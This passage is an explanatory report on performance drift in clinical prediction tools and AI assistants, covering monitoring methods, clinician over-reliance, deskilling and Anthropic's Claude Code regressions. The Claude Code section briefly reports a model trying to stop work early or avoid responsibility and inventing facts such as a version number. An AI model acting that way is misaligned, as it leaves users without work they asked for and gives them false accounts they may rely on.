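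Even when the assumptions hold, there may be too few untreated patients among those for whom the model's performance has declined. The simulations compared clinicians who ignored the model, treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the decline mainly affected the highest-risk patients, heavy trust in the model greatly delayed the alarm, because almost none of those patients went untreated. When the decline also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

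They also replayed records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco through a model for nausea and vomiting, counting anyone who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart began climbing in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The paper lists three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm couldn't show which of them were responsible. It also relied on the first of the two assumptions, which the data can't confirm.

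### Monitoring as a causal question

In their later paper, Feng and colleagues first ask what the hospital wants to monitor. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unplanned within 30 days. The clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment within five days or doesn't. Measuring how often the model was right mixes its accuracy with the effect of the clinicians' response. The causal question is how often it would have been right if every patient had received a follow-up, or if none had. Half of these potential outcomes never happen, so the hospital has to estimate them.

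One way is to give untreated patients more weight the more often similar patients are treated. Suppose 50 patients have an 80% risk of an event without treatment and 50 have a 20% risk, and clinicians treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 10 untreated high-risk patients, with 8 events, and 40 untreated low-risk patients, also with 8 events. The raw rate is 16 out of 50, or 32%. But each untreated high-risk patient stands for five high-risk patients, and each untreated low-risk patient for 1.25 low-risk ones, so the weighted count is 8 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 50 events in 100 patients, which is the rate if nobody were treated. The method fails if clinicians treat every high-risk patient, because there are no untreated ones to weight. It needs *positivity*, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Positivity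 is less likely to hold when the model is accurate and clinicians trust it.

The paper compares three things a hospital could monitor, using either ordinary records or data from patients it randomly assigns to a treatment.

| What to monitor | Needs with ordinary records | Needs with random assignment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often "high risk" and "low risk" prove right, on average | Positivity; conditional exchangeability; a first phase to learn whom staff treat | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee | Can hide a decline in a subgroup |
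| The same, within chosen subgroups | As above, plus enough early data to set a standard for each subgroup | Positivity, plus the same early data | Weak if the decline affects a different subgroup |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any subgroup | Conditional exchangeability | No further assumption | Hard to interpret; the model may have been badly calibrated from the start |

Simulations of twelve kinds of decline also included a naive chart that made no allowance for treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the decline affected everyone, but partly for the wrong reason, because the apparent accuracy of "high risk" predictions had already dropped when clinicians began to act on them. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for over-extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the decline.

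Random assignment sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the risk had changed for patients without one, because ordinary practice already supplied plenty of patients without a follow-up. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overly extreme predictions in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this example. This check still depends on conditional exchangeability, and the simulations didn't cover cases where clinicians act on signs that aren't in the record.

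### Running the tool silently

*Silent deployment* means running the tool on live cases and recording its output without showing it to staff. Staff can't react to predictions they haven't seen, so the predictions can't affect what happens to patients. Staff still treat patients on their own judgement, so the outcomes reflect the risk under usual care, which is what many warning tools are meant to predict.

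Hiding alerts from staff is fairly easy to justify before launch, because patients receive the care they would have had anyway. After launch, the hidden alerts may be ones that would have helped. In the example where clinicians act on 80% of flags, hiding the flags for 100 patients would lead to about 20 more crises if staff would not otherwise have treated them. Hiding a random 5% of flags would lead to about one more crisis per 100 flagged patients, but it would take far longer to produce enough cases for a clear answer. Feng and colleagues (2022) mention withholding recommendations at random as an option "when it is deemed ethical". They also describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system that researchers have linked to fewer hospital deaths. Hiding its alerts would be hard to defend unless there were serious doubt that they still helped.

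A hospital can more easily justify running a new version silently while the old one stays live, since no patient loses an alert. But the old version's alerts still affect the outcomes used to judge the new one. If the old version flags a patient and treatment prevents the crisis, the new version's flag for the same patient looks like a false alarm. A silent trial run before the tool's launch avoids this, but its results reflect the patients and care of that time and may be years out of date when someone suspects drift.

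### Locating the source of a decline

Some recent methods try to identify which patients or variables account for a decline. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents one called SHIFT. It first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than the hospital will tolerate, with separate tests for losses due to changes in the mix of cases and losses due to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If it finds such a subgroup, it then tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the loss. The hospital has to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss it cares about.

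In simulations where the relation had changed for one subgroup, SHIFT detected the problem 56% of the time, against 26% and 6% for two general-purpose tests. When the mix of cases had changed, it detected the problem 94% of the time, against 0% and 46%. The researchers then took a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, where the model's accuracy was 6.1% lower. In one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients, it was 15.4% lower. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test no longer found a significant loss from the mix of cases.

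A variable that SHIFT identifies is only a possible cause of the drift, because the second stage keeps every explanation that the data fail to reject. With little data, it will keep many. Performativity, where acting on predictions changes the outcomes, is a more basic problem. If clinicians respond to more alerts, patients with the same inputs have fewer events. SHIFT would correctly class this as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but that finding could lead a hospital to retrain a model that was working.

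*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a model's current performance before outcomes arrive. The method takes old cases with known outcomes, reweights them to match the current mix of cases, and reproduces any known faults in the current data, for instance by deleting the patient's age as often as it is now missing. The model's performance on these altered cases is the estimate. Undoing one fault at a time then gives an estimate of how much each repair would improve the model's performance.

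The researchers tested this method by adding faults to real datasets. When data were missing from twelve benchmark datasets, its estimates of the F1 score, a measure that combines positive predictive value with the share of events caught, were off by 2.63 points on average, compared with 3.99 for reweighting alone and 4.81 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week test on subscribers to a music service, the researchers used the method to find that a conspicuous fault was hardly worth repairing while another mattered much more. But the method missed a sharp decline in week eight, when the rate of cancellations nearly doubled.

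The method assumes that similar cases have the same outcomes as before, so it can't detect a new relation between inputs and outcomes or a change in how staff respond. This limitation could help a hospital narrow down the cause of a decline. If the model's measured performance is later well below the estimate, the mix of cases and the known faults probably don't explain the whole decline, and a change in how staff respond is another possible cause.

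### A national model for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked the model over five years, with more than five million patients a year. They used the frozen-copy method, rescoring each December's patients with the original formula and checking their outcomes the following March. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They calculated that this meant 18,288 more false positives.

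The AUC stayed stable, and nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value came from events becoming rarer. The share of all patients with an event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. At the start, the top tenth contained about 48% of the events. If that share had not changed, the positive predictive value at the end would have been about 14.4%, almost the same as the actual figure.

The reason events became rarer is less clear. Kolla and colleagues point mainly to the pandemic, which changed how veterans used hospitals and clinics. Nineteen of the model's inputs had also shifted, although retraining the model without them didn't reduce the decline. Another possible explanation is that staff had begun to keep high-scoring patients out of hospital, so those patients now counted as false positives. The timing allows this, because the health service deployed the model in January 2019 and the drop began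 with the December 2019 scores, the first after a full year of use. The outcome period for those scores ran to March 2020, so most of it came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

If that were the main cause, events should have fallen more among high-scoring patients than among the rest. The published counts give these rates:

| Outcomes measured in | Event rate, top tenth | Event rate, everyone else |
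|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18.2% | 2.16% |
| 2018 | 18.7% | 2.23% |
| 2019 | 18.4% | 2.27% |
| 2020 | 15.7% | 1.73% |
| 2021 | 14.2% | 1.71% |

Between 2019 and 2020, the rate fell by about 15% in the top tenth and by about 24% among everyone else. A stronger response to high scores would have produced the opposite pattern, so this drop probably had a more general cause. Between 2020 and 2021, the rate fell by about 10% in the top tenth and barely changed among everyone else. A stronger response could explain this, but so could the pandemic, if the sickest veterans were the most likely to avoid hospital.

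The study measured only one clinical response, palliative care visits. Between 2.6% and 2.9% of high-scoring patients had one each year, with no steady rise, so these visits can't account for much of the decline. The study didn't measure which staff had seen a score, or whether they had responded with a phone call, an earlier appointment or help at home, so it can't rule out a change in clinical response, particularly in the final year.

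## How does use change while the tool stays the same?

Staff at the imaginary hospital may gain less from the warning tool than they did last year, even if it still gives the same scores when the hospital reruns old cases and the patients haven't changed. Staff may check its output less carefully, open the tool less often, use it for different cases or have lost some of their own skill.

### Checking less as trust grows

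Checking advice takes effort, and the effort pays off less often when the advice is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a simple model of this trade-off. A person can either accept the tool's answer or pay a cost to work out the right one. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If each of the tool's answers has an 80% chance of being right, the person checks them all and is always right. If a better tool's answers each have a 92% chance, checking no longer pays, so the person accepts every answer and is right 92% of the time. The better tool leads to worse decisions. (The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, which exaggerates the effect.)

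The same reasoning suggests that over-reliance could grow even if the tool never changes. A new nurse doesn't know how good the tool is and checks most of its output. After a year of mostly good advice, she has less reason to check. She may also check less if the ward gets busier, because she has less time to spare. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify.

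Team accuracy may barely change when staff become more deferential to the tool. In the earlier example, the tool was right in 90% of cases. Staff made the right decision in 96% of those cases and in 50% of the others, so team accuracy was 91.4%. More deferential staff might make the right decision in 99% of cases when the tool is right and 20% when it is wrong. Team accuracy would then be 91.1%, only 0.3 points lower, because staff would also reject good advice less often. But if the tool's accuracy later fell to 84%, the deferential staff would be right in 86.4% of cases, while the more careful staff would have been right in 88.6%. The hospital might notice a problem only after the tool got worse, and then blame the tool for the whole decline.

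Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so the applicants' real scores were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They also did worse on a score that took their stated confidence into account, though the difference in how often their decisions were right was not significant.

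"Falling asleep" only partly explains the recruiters' results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Recruiters with the better AI could have reached about 85% by accepting every recommendation. Each decision was yes or no, so overriding the AI either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. These recruiters must therefore have overridden more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. They put in less effort, but a general warning to trust the AI less could easily have made their decisions worse.

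Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI more favorably, for example as having performed "very well" instead of "well". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behavior more than the accuracy figure did. The experiment also doesn't show over-reliance growing over time. The task took about an hour, and the effects of the different AIs on accuracy were nearly the same in the first and second halves of its main part.

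An experiment with radiologists shows more clearly how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

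All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, as if the tool had earned their trust and then failed, so the experiment can't show how much of their deference came from that early success. It also can't show how they would have done without advice, because it compared only right and wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a comparison with no advice, and wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy well below its usual level.

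### When staff stop opening the tool

Conversely, staff can come to ignore a tool that works. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week evaluation in Nature Medicine of SHAKED, which uses several large language models to advise emergency doctors. The evaluation followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but adoption by doctors fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

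The developers had described much larger benefits. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they said a system called Shaked, apparently the same one, cut admission times at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The evaluation is better evidence because it had a comparison unit, although low use by the end may have hidden some of the benefit.

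Yesil attributes the four-week decline in use to tiredness, because each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance five hours later. But doctors start a new shift rested, so tiredness within shifts can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may also have worn off, or doctors may have learned that most of the tool's advice was what they already knew. In the second case, the advice could have been clinically appropriate without changing decisions, and patients would have lost little when doctors stopped reading it. A hospital could check this by reviewing the unopened suggestions and counting how many would have improved the decision.

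Neglect can also develop within a single day. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day.

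| | First three procedures | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Difference | +10.5 points | −1.0 point |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors respond less to the alerts as the day goes on. General tiredness is a less likely explanation, because detection without AI held steady. The comparison with unaided detection is necessary because experts' performance can also fall during the day without any AI. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

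The Montreal result comes from a conference abstract, and the study did not randomize the order of procedures. Only doctors with long lists perform a fourth procedure, and they may benefit less from AI at any hour. The benefit fell by 11.5 points, but the published intervals for the four rates imply a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 24 points for that drop if the groups are independent, so it could be due to chance. The abstract gives no count of ignored alerts, so alert fatigue remains a guess about the cause.

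False alarms may explain some of the neglect. In *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had the same group of doctors use two colonoscopy systems. Both detected every growth in a standalone test, but one had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and the other 0.6%. Among 3,047 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.3% of those examined without AI, 43.4% with the system that gave more false alarms, and 50.4% with the other. Doctors using the system with more false alarms also more often removed tissue that turned out not to be a true lesion.

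Chung and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, or a "crying wolf" effect. The noisier system also produced ten times as many false alarms lasting between a tenth of a second and a second, long enough for a doctor to notice. The study didn't measure attention, and the two systems may have differed in other ways. Still, the same doctors benefited only from the quieter system, so a hospital with the noisier one should probably try to reduce false alarms before retraining its staff.

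Some users may give up on a tool after an unlucky start. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then asked how much each person would pay to use the tool for a chance to win 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

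If a tool is right 90% of the time, about 7% of users will happen to see three or more errors in their first ten cases. Two nurses could therefore come to treat the same tool differently because one happened to see more errors. But the bids also suggest that people react too little to a tool's record. If the tool does as well for the bidder as it did in the demonstration, a fall in its success rate from 90% to 50% lowers the value of the chance by 20 cents, yet bids fell by only 6 cents.

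### Choosing when to use the tool

Doctors neglected SHAKED more for some tasks than for others. According to Yesil, the odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. When people use a tool mainly for certain cases, its accuracy in use can change a great deal even though the tool stays the same.

Suppose a tool is right in 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones. If hard cases make up 20% of its use, it is right 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91% of the time. If staff start to handle most easy cases on their own, so that hard cases make up 70% of its use, it is right 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for covariate shift, but here the hospital's patients have not changed. To detect the shift, the hospital would have to check the cases in which staff opened the tool, because its admissions as a whole would look normal.

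Staff may be making better decisions than before, despite the ten-point fall. Suppose the hospital has 3,500 cases, 700 of them hard, and staff at first follow the tool in all 3,500. They are right 3,185 times, or 91%. Later they follow it only in the 700 hard cases and 300 easy ones, where it is right 810 times, or 81%. They decide the other 2,500 easy cases themselves.

| Staff accuracy on the easy cases they keep | Right with the tool | Right without it | Team accuracy |
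|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 810 of 1,000 | 2,425 of 2,500 | 92.4% |
| 90% | 810 of 1,000 | 2,250 of 2,500 | 87.4% |

The tool's accuracy in use is 81% in both rows, so that figure can't be used to tell whether selective use is helping. Selective use helps here only if staff are more accurate than the tool's 95% on the easy cases they handle without it.

A hospital can check for selective use by measuring the tool's accuracy separately for each kind of case. If the figures are still 95% and 75%, the change in the mix of cases explains the fall in overall accuracy. But if staff start saving the tool for the hardest of the hard cases, its accuracy on "hard" cases will also fall, and the tool will seem to have got worse. Running a fixed set of old cases through the current version avoids this problem, because staff can't change which cases are in the set.

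Use outside the intended purpose is riskier, because the tool may never have been accurate for the new task. Ethan Mollick describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave consultants a task poorly suited to AI, combining a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Consultants without AI got it right 84% of the time, while those who used AI got it right 60 to 70% of the time. An AI that helps with other tasks can therefore make people less accurate than they would be working alone.

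On the imaginary ward, managers might start to use the deterioration score to decide who can go home. A patient may have a low score because the ward is providing oxygen and fluids, and the score would then be a poor guide to how that patient would do without them. An audit of the tool's alerts would show nothing wrong, since they would still be as accurate as before for patients who stayed. The hospital would be more likely to find the problem by asking staff which decisions they use the score for, or by checking whether people who plan discharges have started to look it up.

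Applying a tool to new kinds of patients can cause similar trouble, as happened with Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model.

### Do unaided skills fade?

Regular use of a tool may also affect what people can do without it. The best-known evidence is the Polish study mentioned earlier (Budzyń et al., 2025), in which doctors' unaided adenoma detection fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study in detail. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the four centers introduced AI, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. After adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex, they found that the odds of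 detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later examinations.

Critics doubt that AI caused the fall in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes in the middle of the study. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. It is also unclear whether every patient in the later group was randomly assigned to an unaided examination.

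Men were more likely to have adenomas, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. This difference between the groups should have raised detection, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. The objection about workload is more serious, but comparing unaided detection on busy and quiet days at the same centers would help test it.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation" in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining to view.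 This does no harm while the AI is on, but it could lower detection when the AI is off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and co-authors say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Later studies have not confirmed the decline. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Of all 13 doctors in the trial, six did worse after the AI was removed, five did better and two stayed about the same.

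The two studies also measured unaided performance under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears some time after doctors stop using AI.

A study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design, because its doctors examined patients both with and without AI throughout. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which defends that study against criticism, reports that detection held up with no evidence of deskilling. It also says doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when they worked without AI, which could mean they had learned from it. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could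 have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

If the Polish effect is real, it could also distort estimates of how much AI helps. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. In trials where the same doctors examined patients both with and without AI, using AI may have lowered their unaided detection and so inflated the eight-point gap. Zhou notes that finding out whether this happened would require a close look at each trial's design.

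Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods of practice with it switched off. Those periods could also help hospitals tell a change in habit from a loss of skill. If detection recovers within a few sessions, the doctors had probably just stopped searching as carefully. If it stays low for months, they may need retraining.

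## Can the fault lie between the model and the user?

Suppose the imaginary hospital installs a new version of its warning tool that is more accurate than the old one on the same cases. The nurses are as skilled and careful as they were last year. Team accuracy can still fall, because the nurses learned when to trust the tool by working with the old version.

### A better tool and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose tool predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may accept bad advice that the old version would not have given.

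They call an update *locally compatible* with a user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a *compatibility score* that leaves the user out:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930. If the new version corrects 30 errors and introduces none, C is 1. If it corrects 80 and introduces 50, C is 850 ÷ 900, or about 0.94. Standalone accuracy is 93% either way, but in the second case users face 50 errors they had no reason to expect.

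To test whether this matters, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to sort objects into defective and sound ones with advice from an AI. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects, but they could learn where the AI went wrong, for example on blue squares. Accepting its answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than workers who kept the old AI, because they had to relearn where the AI went wrong.

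Under these payments, the loss could be large. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 answers and has the other 20 computed, so all 100 are right and the worker earns $3.20. If an update then moves all the errors to objects the worker trusts, 15 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong, so 85 of the 100 are right and the worker earns 20 cents. Team accuracy falls by 15 points even though standalone accuracy rises by five. Under the earlier split between tool and use, the whole loss would be attributed to use, because *w* drops from 1 to 0, although the worker is doing exactly what worked before.

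Workers in the experiment got immediate feedback on every answer. Nurses often learn much later whether an alert was right, so they would probably take longer to adjust. But they can examine the patient, so they may catch some new errors that the workers had no way to notice.

Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making errors on cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for three tasks that included predicting deaths in hospital. The larger training set always improved the AUC, but the second model was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right. Routine updates may well get a higher share of them right, since a first model trained on 200 examples is crude. The researchers also added a training penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. A small penalty made updates more compatible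 with little loss of accuracy, but making them highly compatible reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, with gains that varied widely between users.

### Updates that users can't interpret

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, also points out that users often can't tell why an update has changed a tool's advice, a problem he calls *update opacity*. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms and history, but the tool gives one diagnosis in March and, after an update, a different one in April. The doctor has to decide which to believe, and the newer answer isn't necessarily better. Even an expert who inspects the model can't say why the two versions give different outputs for the same input. A doctor who works at two hospitals can face the same problem if each has retrained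 the tool on its own records.

Human experts also change their advice without explanation, and guidelines change for reasons that many doctors never learn, so it may seem a double standard to worry only about AI. Hatherley replies that doctors can ask a colleague for reasons, that a small update can alter a model's answers dramatically, and that a model can influence far more decisions than one expert. This reply is weaker for guidelines, since nobody can question a document and a guideline may also affect millions of patients. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes to guidelines cause trouble too, as they did with advice on protective equipment early in the pandemic.

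The sorting experiment is evidence against another reply, that users don't need reasons if testing has shown the new version to be reliable, because some teams did worse when the AI became more reliable. But the experiment also suggests that users can manage without reasons, since the workers learned only that the AI failed on blue squares, not why. An *update card*, a short note listing what has changed in each release, might have been enough to warn the doctor about elderly patients. Hatherley is less hopeful about such cards because they describe a model's general behavior, not its reasoning, and give busy staff more to read. Raising the compatibility score is also difficult, because the score requires known right answers and doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it.

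### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can read and edit files by itself, but programmers can still decide which changes to keep. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints about the tool to three changes in the product layer. The API, which lets other software call Anthropic's Claude models directly, was unaffected.

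| Change | In force | What users noticed | How Anthropic identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Users objected to a change it had announced |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices | An investigation that took more than a week |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Removing lines from the prompt and testing again |

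*Reasoning effort* controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort than at high effort, and much faster on most tasks. The company thought the extra speed was worth the loss in intelligence, but later called that judgement wrong.

The bug was harder to find. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests missed this, partly because it happened only in sessions that had been idle. Staff then had trouble reproducing it because of two unrelated changes, an internal experiment and a change to how reasoning appeared on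 screen. The display change suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the customer version.

The third change was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The change passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

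Two programmers could have disagreed about whether Claude Code had got worse, and both could have been right. Someone who had chosen high effort would have avoided the first problem, and someone who never left a session idle would have avoided the second. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes widespread speculation among users that the company had weakened Claude to save computing power, which Anthropic denied. Other users assumed that the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Anthropic said the fault lay in neither the model nor its users, although the company had knowingly given up some quality for speed in the first change.

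That first change is also hard to classify as either a fault in the tool or a change in its use. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box and later added reminders that users could change it, but most stayed on medium. Some may have preferred faster answers, while others may not have noticed the change or known what they were losing. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the change online as bcherny, one programmer replied that they had learned of it only after the quality of the output plunged, and that they lost about a day's work as a result.

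In March, the tool's standalone accuracy fell at whatever setting people were actually using but stayed the same at the best available setting. An evaluator who uses the first measure will conclude that the tool got worse, and one who uses the second will conclude that people began to use it badly. The repair is the same either way. Restoring the old default helped everyone who had left the setting alone, without anyone having to persuade them to change it.

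### One user's logs

Some users gathered their own evidence. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a programmer posting as benvanik (2026) had Claude analyze the logs of 6,852 sessions from January 30 to April 1. The model read 6.6 files per edit in the first two weeks but only 2.0 by mid-March, while the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis also estimated that the model's reasoning had become about two thirds shorter by late February, and linked the decline in quality to an update that hid the reasoning from users.

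Cherny replied that the update changed only what users saw and did not reduce the reasoning. The update also kept the reasoning out of the logs stored on users' computers, which had probably affected the analysis. Cherny confirmed two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. The release of Opus 4.6 on February 9 let the model set how long it reasoned, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium. Users could reverse both changes.

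Cherny's explanation weakens the case against hidden reasoning, but it doesn't account for the drop in reading before editing, which the logs recorded whether or not the reasoning was visible. That drop was also well under way by mid-February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's April account. The new model, or its control over its own reasoning, would fit the timing better. The programmer also went from running at most three sessions at once in February to between five and ten or more in March, which could explain some of the March figures but not a decline that started earlier.

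Some of the other evidence is weaker. The programmer wrote a script to catch phrases the model used when it tried to stop work early or avoid responsibility. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the programmer wrote it in response to this behavior, so the lack of earlier matches may mean only that the script wasn't running yet.

The company could answer one question quickly from its own records. In a follow-up post, bcherny reported on five transcripts from a user who had complained. Every request had been sent at high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a software version number, it had done no reasoning. bcherny suspected the feature that let the model set its own reasoning time and suggested switching it off. One user then reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results.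 Anthropic's April account doesn't list this feature among the causes.

In the April case, Anthropic could rule out the API immediately, but it couldn't have done so in August and September 2025, when the faults were in the systems that run the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one bug that sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much more trouble than others. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

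### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

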